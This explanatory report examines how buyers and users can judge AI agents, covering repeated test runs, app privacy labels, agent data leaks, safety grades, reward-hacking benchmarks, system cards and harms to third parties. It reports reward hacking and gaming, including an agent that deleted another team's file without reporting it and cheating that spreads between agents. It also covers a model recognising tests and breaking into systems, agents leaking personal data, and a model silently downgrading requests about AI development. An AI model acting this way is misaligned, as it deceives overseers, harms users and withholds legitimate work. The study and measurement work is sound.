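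This method is hardest to apply to agents because their tools act on a world that has changed since the log was recorded. The Lisbon flight from last month's log is no longer on sale, so the airline's response has to be simulated. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation in which a customer-service company's agent received made-up responses whenever it called a tool that could change something. The simulation ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught faulty tool calls before they reached customers. But it didn't test how the real systems would respond or what lasting effects the agent's actions would have. Even if it had tested both, 100 conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

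### What more runs can't fix

More runs reduce the error from chance, but they don't help if the next task is of a kind that the earlier runs never included. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that contained signs of both a real and a simulated environment and had no solution within its scope. Repeating its existing tests, however many times, would not have shown how Mythos 5 would behave in such an exercise.

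Changing the agent also weakens the evidence from past runs, and even a small change can matter. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at zero, a gap much larger than the random variation between repeated passes. A newer model isn't always safer. Opus 5 generally behaved better than its predecessors when Anthropic placed it partway through the old incidents, but in the research model's transcript it backed off less often than the research model did.

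Testers can miss a change for the worse even when they look for one. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only the first included early exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure instead of breaking rules. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Small differences take many runs to detect. A tester needs about 3,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% failure rate from a 2% rate.

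For these reasons, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on when a one-time certificate is enough and when an agent needs continuous checks. The report, based on a workshop with 30 experts, also raises the questions of who should watch for changes in behaviour after release and what should happen when an agent gets an update or a new tool. If the travel company connects its agent to a new payment system, millions of old runs are still useful evidence about how the agent searches for flights, but much weaker evidence about how it pays.

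A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Anthropic warns that models may learn to recognise tests and behave better in them, which would make the measured failure rate too low. But in every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had written, correctly, that the systems, or at least the people it dealt with, weren't real. The 82% rate may therefore be higher than it would be against targets the model believed were real, though the original incident shows that the model can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. Increasing the number of runs from 150 to 15,000 would cut the margin of error from about six percentage points to 0.6, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves when it believes the targets are real.

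## Are privacy labels accurate, and can they describe an agent?

A privacy label summarizes, in a standard format, what data a product collects and shares. It can help someone choose between two travel-booking agents when they can't test each one 3,000 times. Phone apps have carried such labels for years, so researchers have had time to check them.

*Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Birrell and Juneja, 2023) traces privacy labels to 2001, when members of the US Federal Trade Commission called for something like the nutrition labels on food. In 2009, Kelley and colleagues designed a label for websites, a grid of data types and purposes. People found out what a website did with their data faster and more accurately from the grid than from an ordinary privacy policy. Apple began requiring labels for new and updated apps in December 2020. Google introduced its own labels in April 2022 and made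 them compulsory that July.

Apple's and Google's labels cover different things. Apple's separates data used to track people, data linked to their identity and data not linked to it. Google's separates the data an app collects from the data it shares with third parties, and shows whether the app encrypts data in transit. Each company has its own exemptions. Google, for example, doesn't count data as "shared" if it goes to a service provider that processes it only on the developer's behalf. An accurate label can therefore read "No data shared with third parties" even though the app sends data to an outside analytics company.

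Developers fill in the labels themselves. Apple doesn't validate their answers, according to *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2023), and Google doesn't systematically verify them, according to *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026). Users tend to assume that someone checks the labels. Kelley and colleagues found that people were more likely to think they had misunderstood a label than to think it was wrong.

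### Checking labels against what apps send

The most direct way to check a privacy label is to run the app and record what it sends. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this for 5,102 iPhone apps. Software tapped through each app for three minutes, recorded the data the app sent over the internet and inferred what the data was for. The label was wrong or incomplete for 3,423 apps (67%). Of these, 3,281 sent at least one kind of data that the label left out, often a user or device identifier or the user's location.

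The researchers mostly picked apps that could access sensitive data or whose labels contradicted their policies, so the rate for the whole store may be quite different. Lin and colleagues report that Koch and colleagues found undeclared data in the traffic of only 16% of 1,687 iPhone apps. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arkalakis and colleagues found that 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their practices. These rates differ so much that no single figure describes labels in general, and the choice of apps and the definition of an error clearly affect the result a great deal.

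This method also misses many mismatches. In a sample of apps that people also explored by hand, the software caught only about 60% of the total. It often couldn't get past login screens. About one in nine of the mismatches it reported was a false alarm. A confirmed mismatch shows that a label is wrong, but a label may also be wrong when the software detects nothing undeclared in three minutes of testing.

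### Checking labels against other documents

Comparing a label with the same developer's privacy policy takes less work. Silva and colleagues took 3,400 policies covering 7,770 popular Android games and compared each policy with the label of the most downloaded game it covered. The two differed in 53% of cases. They differed in 61% of cases for 1,254 policies covering other kinds of app.

Khatun and Bello compared privacy labels and policies for 6,051 Android apps, using Google's 14 categories of data, such as location and messages. The two documents disagreed on 33% of the entries about collection and 31% of those about sharing. More than 90% of apps had at least one disagreement, but each app had 14 categories in which one could occur. If every category had an independent 33% chance of a mismatch, 99.6% of apps would have at least one.

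Agreement on two-thirds of the entries isn't as good as it sounds, though. Both documents leave many categories blank, so they would often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.31 for collection and 0.16 for sharing. The documents agreed on 69% of the sharing entries, and a kappa of 0.16 implies that they would have agreed on about 63% by chance alone.

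A mismatch between a privacy label and a privacy policy doesn't prove which one is wrong, as Khatun and Bello acknowledge. In most cases the policy mentions data that the label omits. The developer may have left something off the label, or a lawyer may have written the policy to cover data that the app never handles. Silva and colleagues found many kinds of data in games' policies that had no counterpart in the games' code, and they suspect that developers want broad consent in advance.

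Shared policies also inflate the mismatches. About 65% of the games shared a policy with other games, so a puzzle game's label might omit location data that the policy lists only because the developer's racing game uses it. On average, a label covered 24% of the kinds of data that the policy said the developer collected. When Silva and colleagues pooled the labels of all games under one policy, average coverage rose by only nine percentage points, so sharing a policy explains a small part of the gap.

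If a policy said only "we may share your information", Khatun and Bello counted every category the app collected as shared. This choice probably adds mismatches, although they report that sharing still looked less consistent than collection when they tried alternatives.

Ali and colleagues analysed 474,669 iPhone apps and found that 97% of those labelled "Data Not Collected" had a privacy policy indicating that they did collect data. Many of these policies may come from templates, so this doesn't prove that 97% of the labels are false. But the conflict gives users good reason to doubt at least one of the two documents.

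Silva and colleagues cite a study by Khandelwal and colleagues that compared the labels of more than 100,000 apps across the two stores and found that 60% of the apps had inconsistent labels. The same company presumably filled in both forms for each app, but it could answer both honestly and still produce different labels, because the iPhone and Android versions may contain different code and the stores define collection and sharing differently.

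### Confusion and deceit

Developers often don't know what their own apps collect. They build apps partly from other companies' code, for example to show advertisements or count visits, and they have to declare whatever that code collects. Some of these companies publish guides to filling in the label. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 guides against the data that the code sent and found that nine were incorrect, four were incomplete and one was too vague to use. Flurry's analytics code, for example, collected precise location from 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare location, so a developer who followed it carefully would have published a false label.

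The labels' terms also cause mistakes. In interviews with 12 iPhone developers, Li and colleagues found that some misunderstood "Data Linked to You" and others forgot about data they collected. Developers also declare data that their apps don't collect. This is unlikely to be deceit, because a dishonest developer gains nothing by over-reporting.

Other cases look less innocent. Xiao and colleagues flagged 15 apps labeled "Data Not Collected" that were made by Appy Pie, a company that builds apps automatically for other businesses. One of them, for a beauty clinic, sent users' precise location to Appy Pie's own servers. The company almost certainly knew what its servers received, but a careless default setting could have produced the same labels as a deliberate lie. The labels of another 347 apps gave "App Functionality" as the purpose for collecting data that the researchers' classifier linked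 to advertising. Developers had a motive to mislabel the purpose, because users are more willing to share data for a useful function than for advertising, but the traffic can't show whether they intended to mislead.

The remedy for an inaccurate label depends on whether the developer was confused or dishonest. Better guides and clearer terms would help a confused developer, but a dishonest one will change a label only if somebody checks it.

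### Whether people notice, understand and act on labels

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users, most of whom didn't know that privacy labels existed. Once they saw examples, participants found the labels useful, but many didn't trust them. Lin and colleagues then interviewed 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users. On Android, the short version of a label may show two kinds of data followed by "+5 others", and users must tap to see the rest. Most Android participants didn't tap, so they missed important information. Most were also surprised by what Google's definitions leave out.

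Labels can still influence choices. In an experiment by Kelley and colleagues, people choosing between otherwise similar apps tended to pick the more private one when they saw a label. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Garg and colleagues, who found that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data, so enough users apparently read labels to affect demand, even if most never do. Developers therefore have an incentive to publish inaccurate labels, since honest disclosure can drive customers away and probably no one will check.

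Adding information from other sources to a label might help. In *Beyond Privacy Labels*, Shiri, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed ten people Snapchat's label along with a summary of the privacy policy, excerpts from the policy, user reviews, and ratings from a volunteer project that grades companies' terms. Participants liked the summary's clarity, but most distrusted it because an AI had drafted it, even though the researchers had checked and corrected the text. They considered the policy the most authoritative source, although most had never read a privacy policy.

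The researchers recruited these ten people through personal contacts and asked for their opinions about one app, so the study can't show whether the additions lead to better choices. It does suggest that trust is a poor guide to accuracy. Snapchat wrote both the policy and the label, and the researchers chose the app partly because the two disagreed.

### Why an agent is harder to label

An app's developer largely determines in the code what data the app reads and where that data goes. The code may be complicated and the label may be wrong, but the app's behavior is usually stable enough for a label to describe. An agent, however, decides during each run what to read, what to write and which tools to send data to.

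Suppose an email assistant has a label with three lines: "Reads your mail", "Sends search terms to a web search service" and "Does not share identity numbers". The developer believes all three are true. The assistant has no tool for sending identity numbers, and the developer has instructed the model to keep them private.

A user who is looking for a flat types, "Check that this letting agency is genuine, and send them whatever they still need." The mailbox also holds an old tax letter with the user's Social Security number, which identity thieves in the United States can use to open accounts. The same request could lead to two quite different runs:

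| Step | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opens the agency's latest email | Opens the agency's email and the tax letter |
| Searching | Searches for the agency's name | Searches for the agency's name along with text from the tax letter, including the number |
| Replying | Asks which documents the agency needs | Attaches the tax letter |

The label is true of the design and of the run on the left but false of the run on the right, even though the software is the same in both runs. Inspecting the code wouldn't reveal the problem, because the search tool accepts whatever text the model generates.

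The developer could write "May share anything in your mailbox with any service". That would be true of every run, but every email assistant could carry the same label, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The developer could also publish a failure rate. But 3,000 test runs without a leak would only support a claim that the assistant leaks in at most about one run in 1,000, and the real rate would depend on what each user keeps in the mailbox and asks the assistant to do.

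It may not be clear whether a leak has occurred. A letting agency might need an identity number for a credit check, so the user may have wanted the agent to send it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses this problem under the name "contextual integrity", the principle that information from one setting shouldn't flow into another where it doesn't belong. It warns that an agent with access to someone's whole digital life can easily break this principle, and mentions a startup's agent that in 2025 accidentally disclosed confidential information about a possible company acquisition. A label listing "email content" and "message recipients" could have been accurate for that agent.

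### What agents have been caught sending

The largest direct comparison covers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up by writing instructions. A creator who connects one to an outside service must list the information to send and link to a privacy policy. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues checked whether the policies for 5,286 such GPTs mentioned the personal data on these lists. The GPTs came from an existing dataset and from listings the team gathered in April 2024.

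| Policy | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions all the personal data | 792 | 15% |
| Mentions some of it, or is vague | 2,258 | 43% |
| Is missing, unusable or mentions none of it | 2,004 | 38% |
| Not in English, so not assessed | 232 | 4% |

The 15% figure makes the policies look better than they were. Of those 792 GPTs, 753 sent no personal data, so their policies had nothing to disclose. By the study's counts, more than 3,900 GPTs asked for at least one kind of personal data, and only the remaining 39, about 1%, had a policy that covered all of it.

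However, the researchers define personal data broadly. About two-thirds of the personal items on the lists were conversation text, web addresses or the user's language. Omitting language from a policy is a minor fault, but omitting conversation text is more serious because that text can contain anything the user types.

Carrillo and colleagues also set up three services of their own to see what a GPT would send. The weather service received only the location the user had typed. A service that asked for the user's original text received the whole message, including names, although the description told the model to mask sensitive details. A service for writing CVs received every personal detail the model could find in the message. Three services are too few to show how often this happens, but the second result shows why a developer shouldn't base a label on an instruction to the model.

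Custom GPTs should be among the easiest agents to describe, since their creators list in advance what each service will receive. An agent that uses a web browser is harder to describe because it can type anything into any form. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* reports on an academic study of eight such agents, all released or updated in 2025. The researchers found 30 vulnerabilities, at least one in each agent. Seven of the eight ran their model on remote servers, so the provider received detailed information about every page the user's agent visited.

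The researchers gave the agents a fictitious person's details and watched what the agents passed on. Three agents gave personal information to websites when the task didn't require it, and three did so when a site required the details before showing its content. The information included login credentials, race and sexual orientation. One agent tried to submit a credit card number. Another worked out the user's postal code from the internet connection and gave it to a site to see prices.

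The study didn't compare this behaviour with the companies' labels or policies, and the companies may have fixed some of the problems since. Still, a label probably couldn't have warned users about the postal code. They hadn't given it to the agent, and the agent needed it only because of the website it was visiting.

### Checking each run, and limits that software enforces

A label might work better if software compared each run with it. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu present a tool that makes a similar comparison with privacy policies, and they define compliance for a single run instead of for a product. Whenever the agent handles a piece of personal data, the tool records what the data is, how the agent got it, what the agent is using it for, who receives it and how long the agent keeps it. The run complies if the policy permits each combination.

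AudAgent has four language models translate the policy into a list of permitted combinations and keeps the ones they agree on. A program on the user's computer then scans the agent's messages for personal data and checks each item against the list. Users can add their own rules. In one demonstration, a user forbade an agent to give personal email addresses to outside tools, then asked it to find out more about a friend called Bob. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to use Bob's email address, but AudAgent flagged the agent's web search because it broke the user's rule. In blocking mode, AudAgent can stop such a search before anything leaves the computer.

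Zheng and colleagues also tested how four agents handled a Social Security number. None of the model companies' policies explicitly protected such numbers. All four agents refused to put the number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a tool for saving files, the agents built on Claude and Gemini went ahead, the one built on DeepSeek warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the one built on GPT-4o refused. These models are now old and the test used only two requests, so it can't rank today's agents. But the researchers could stop all four agents from sending the number by adding a rule of a few lines to AudAgent, even if the model tried to send it.

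AudAgent depends on privacy policies that are often too vague to check. In RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, Zheng says they are "often too high level". The four models found between 12 and 20 categories of data in the same Gemini policy. AudAgent also reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant", which leaves out most of what contextual integrity covers. And it can't detect what a search company does with a query after receiving it.

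This kind of enforcement is the best argument for labelling agents. A label can accurately state what the harness makes impossible, even if nobody can predict what the model will do. If the harness gives the email assistant no access to the folder with the tax letter, "Cannot read your Tax folder" is true of every run. The same goes for "Cannot email anyone you haven't approved" if the harness blocks all other recipients. A tester can check these claims by trying to make the agent violate them, without estimating how often the model behaves well.

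"Blocks identity numbers" is a weaker promise, because the software has to recognise a number before it can block it. A filter that looks for nine digits may miss a number the model has spelled out in words, or one in a scanned attachment. Buyers should therefore trust limits on what an agent can open and whom it can contact more than a claim that it filters out sensitive content.

Such a label would also suit what people seem to want. Participants in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) wanted a fixed label for comparing products before choosing one, and interactive answers to specific questions later. The fixed label could list the agent's enforced limits, since these don't change from run to run. The interactive answers could come from a record of what the agent read and sent.

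Strict limits make an agent less useful, though. An assistant that can't read the Tax folder can't help with a tax return, and one that can email only approved people has to interrupt the user for approval before it first writes to the letting agency. Once the user has approved the agency, the limit on recipients no longer stops the assistant from sending it anything in the mailbox.

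## What does a safety grade or system card tell a buyer?

The travel company may want to replace the model inside its booking agent. Strict limits in the harness can stop any model from paying an unapproved airline, but the company still needs to know which model will behave best within those limits. It will probably look for a safety grade, and it may also read the developer's system card, a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Few buyers could run thousands of tests themselves, so grades and system cards are often the best evidence they have.

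### What "Good" means

MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, grades chatbots on safety with a benchmark called AILuminate. It rates OpenAI's GPT-4o mini "Good". That model is old now, but its grade is a useful example because MLCommons explains how it grades.

MLCommons tests the chatbot with prompts that imitate malicious or vulnerable users. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. According to MLCommons, the official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language, and a group of specially tuned AI models judges the responses. The grade depends on how many of the chatbot's responses violate the benchmark's standard, compared with those of a reference system. The reference combines the results of the two best-performing small models that anyone can download.

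| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the best small open models, and MLCommons warns that it doesn't mean risk-free. For chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, "Good" covers violation rates from 12.2% to 36.6%, which implies that the reference system gave violating responses to about 24% of those prompts. For hate, the range is 5.6% to 16.7%. A chatbot that failed on 20% of the prompts in both categories would be graded "Good" on weapons and "Fair" on hate.

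Only the "Excellent" grade has a fixed limit on violations. If the private prompts are split equally among the hazards, each hazard has 1,000, and a chatbot must have no violations on a hazard to be graded "Excellent" on it. Even with no violations, its true failure rate on that hazard could be as high as 0.3%.

The results page lists the model as "GPT-4o mini (API)" and the benchmark as version 1.0. It omits the test date, the dated release of the model, and settings such as the temperature. The test date matters because the grade is relative to a reference. Small open models have presumably become safer since version 1.0, so the same responses might earn a lower grade against a newer reference.

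The benchmark also tests only single replies to single prompts, and the chatbot has no tools. A travel-booking agent built on GPT-4o mini could overpay for every flight without affecting the model's grade. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* says the organization is developing a separate standard for agent reliability. In a draft, MLCommons (2026) proposes maturity levels for agent benchmarks, starting with "Research Grade", and asks for feedback on them.

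### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior known as reward hacking. For each of 25 scenarios, Gray Swan counts the runs in which an agent cheated, then averages the results.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the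 deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is too large to be due to chance. This result is much more useful to the travel company than a chatbot grade because the tests involve agents doing tasks. It is also a plain rate, so it doesn't depend on how other models did.

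The company still can't see whether the scenarios resemble its own work, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers don't train their models on them. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Another uncertainty is how testers decide that an agent cheated. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that testers usually rely on people or language models to judge this, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants ways to cheat in a set of programming tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of cheating cases more dependable, but it may leave out ways of cheating that nobody planted.

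Buyers also need to check what a percentage measures. For chemical misuse, the tracker gives the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt, which is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

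Most tests of agents come with less information than this. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on whether they reported the test, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the kinds of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older tests without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none described the software environment fully enough for another team to recreate it exactly. The averages are rough because one person did all the scoring in a single pass. Ghaderi began the audit because papers often report different results for the same model on the same test, and readers can't tell why.

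### What a certificate covers

A certificate usually gives a buyer even less detail. Many business products have a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over security and data. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed 30 agents, found documented compliance standards for all but five of them, but 25 of the 30 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. So a buyer can much more easily learn whether an agent's maker meets a compliance standard than how often the agent does something harmful.

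HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is a typical case. Staufer and colleagues, who compiled the index, report that it has several compliance certifications and that a security firm tested whether outsiders could break in. But HubSpot didn't publish the test's method or results. Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether an agent might make mistakes of its own, such as sending a customer the wrong contract.

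Newer certificates, such as AIUC-1, are meant specifically for agents. A buyer would still need to know which version of the agent the testers examined, which tools it had, how many failures they accepted and when they tested it. If the agent had no access to a payment tool during testing, for example, the certificate isn't evidence that it can be trusted with one.

### How an accurate grade can mislead

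Even a properly run test can give a buyer the wrong impression, often because the grade covers a model while the buyer gets an agent built on it. The harness can change the results a great deal, as Claude Opus 4.5's coding scores in two harnesses showed. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers risk "false assurance from model-only documentation". For Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot the harness, and the business the instructions and permissions. A grade for the model covers only OpenAI's part, and none of the three can fully inspect what the others contributed.

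The grade may also stop applying when agents work together, so a 1% cheating rate for a single agent may be a poor guide to a team of twenty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. If that cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and if an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did. The cheating also carried over to a new task with no record of teammates' work, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

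An average score can hide a serious weakness. On Gray Swan's test, an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. An agent that cheated occasionally in every scenario could get the same score. The travel company could accept the first agent if it cheated only in a scenario about writing software, but not if the scenario involved payments. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so the company can check for some of these differences.

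AILuminate's overall grade has the same problem. The charts imply that the reference system fails on about 19% of prompts on average, so a chatbot needs a rate below about 9.4% to be "Very Good" overall. Take an imaginary chatbot that fails on 60% of weapons prompts but only 4% of prompts in each of the other 11 categories. If every category has the same number of prompts, its overall failure rate is

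$$\frac{60\% + 11 \times 4\%}{12} \approx 8.7\%.$$

A system could be graded "Very Good" overall but only "Fair" on weapons. MLCommons shows the hazards separately, so a buyer can see the weaker grade by reading beyond the overall one.

Models can also rank differently on different hazards. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. An agent that reads hundreds of hotel websites may face this danger more often than it has a chance to cheat, so the travel company shouldn't choose GPT-6.2 Astra for its 0.8% alone.

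A grade can also go out of date, or belong to a different model with a similar name. The cheating rates of the Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, so a buyer learns fairly little from "built on Gemini 4". Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, but a buyer can't assume that an update will bring an improvement. If the developer changes the model inside an agent without telling customers, those customers may be relying on a grade for a model they no longer use.

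Finally, the buyer's tasks may differ from those in the test. Suppose two models each cheat in 4% of a tester's runs, and the travel company then tries both on 200 of its own refund requests. One model claims a refund the customer isn't owed in two of them, and the other does so in 30 (invented figures). If none of the tester's scenarios involved refunds, both published rates could be accurate without reflecting this difference. Another buyer, whose agent never handles refunds, might find the two models equally good.

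The sensible way for the travel company to use a grade is to rule out the worst models. It could drop those that cheat in half of all runs and test the rest on its own bookings, in its own harness.

### What developers publish about their agents

Most agents have no grade, so buyers depend on what the developers choose to publish. To measure how much that is, Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and chose 30 widely used, general-purpose agents. They filled in 45 fields for each one from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without testing the agents themselves, and a second person checked every entry. Each company had four weeks to correct its entries, but the researchers got substantive comments on only four agents.

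Eight of the 45 fields cover safety topics such as guardrails, outside testing and known incidents. Of the 240 entries in those fields, 135 (56%) were missing, most often for business agents.

| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety entries |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

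The browser agents offer users the fewest chances to step in during a task, yet more than half of their safety entries were empty. Across all 30 agents, developers had published capability benchmark results for nine but agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that, among the 13 most autonomous agents, these four were the only ones with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

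An agent may have a safeguard even if its entry is empty. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that there was none. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or may show them to large customers on request. The researchers read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages. The index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025, so developers may have filled some gaps since.

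An undisclosed test is of little use to a buyer, who can't tell a careful company that publishes nothing from a careless one. A large customer can ask for the results before signing a contract, but someone who downloads a browser agent at home usually can't.

Developers also leave out a lot about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025. Neither index measures safety, so a developer that thoroughly documented a dangerous product could still score well.

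### When developers had to correct themselves

The largest developers publish far more than most buyers can read. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and deception, plus a change log. Many people rely on commentators to find the parts that matter. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through that card section by section and skips results that look as expected.

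A buyer can easily miss an important fact in a long system card. The system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was 319 pages long. It disclosed that the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A researcher using Fable 5 to build an AI system might get a less capable model without being told.

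The card was accurate, but customers couldn't tell which model had written which answer. A company that tried Fable 5 for this kind of work might have blamed it for another model's mistakes. Grades for Fable 5 wouldn't have covered the other model's answers. A log could have helped only if Anthropic's servers reported which model had replied.

AI researchers found the passage and complained. The day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the switch visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and customers' software would receive a reason when the model refused a request. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restriction, which it said didn't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

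Anthropic's other correction took six months. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, rated the risks from its models as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a second report in August raised two of those ratings to low, for quite different reasons.

The first change was to the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it chose the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty. Senior staff had disagreed about the decision. The ratings are therefore judgements rather than measured rates like Gray Swan's, and a buyer can't convert the change into a number of extra failures.

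The second change corrected the February report. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged messages, so nobody could find a problem without reading the raw transcripts. The February report hadn't considered these platforms. Anthropic now says it should have rated the risk then as low.

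Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably did little harm, but the first rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off. Anthropic concluded that other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist.

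The August report also changed what one of the ratings measures. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the report says the company's models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. A buyer who compared only the verdicts in the two reports would miss that Anthropic had raised the threshold.

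Critics could object to the Fable 5 downgrade only because Anthropic had put it in the system card, and the February rating could be corrected only because there was one, so these episodes are not just reasons to distrust such documents. The August report also contains findings that a company would rather not publish. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents, asked it to review a draft, and printed its criticisms. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and another was that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident that the model described as among the most informative about alignment. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

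A review by the company's own model does not replace an outside audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand one of these reports but had not done so. Still, a buyer who counts disclosed problems may penalise the developer that disclosed the most. Claude Code is one of eight agents in the AI Agent Index with known incidents or reported security concerns, and the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus, another of those eight agents, had information in only one field, apparently the one for the problem itself.

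## Can a person harmed by someone else's agent find out what happened?

Grades and system cards help people who are choosing an agent, but an agent's mistakes can also harm people who never chose one. Suppose Maria Costa has booked a hotel room in Lisbon for 12 March. A stranger, Paulo Costa, has booked a room at the same hotel for the same date and tells his agent to cancel it. The hotel's cancellation form asks only for a surname and an arrival date. The agent fills it in, and the hotel's software cancels the first matching booking, which is Maria's. The agent tells Paulo that his room is cancelled, and when Maria arrives, she finds out that she has no booking.

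To put this right, Maria has to learn that an agent sent the request and whose agent it was. She then needs to see the part of the record that concerns her, and to get her room back or compensation for it.

### Did an agent do it?

Maria can only begin with the hotel. Its server probably has the time of the request, the contents of the form and the internet address the request came from. It may also have the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program identifies itself to a website. If the agent sends the same string as Google Chrome, the request looks as if a person filled in the form.

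Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents in their index published stable user-agent strings and ranges of internet addresses, which websites can use to recognise them. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and home or local internet addresses, so their traffic blends in with ordinary browsing. Browser Use advertised that it browses "like a human" and gets past systems meant to block bots.

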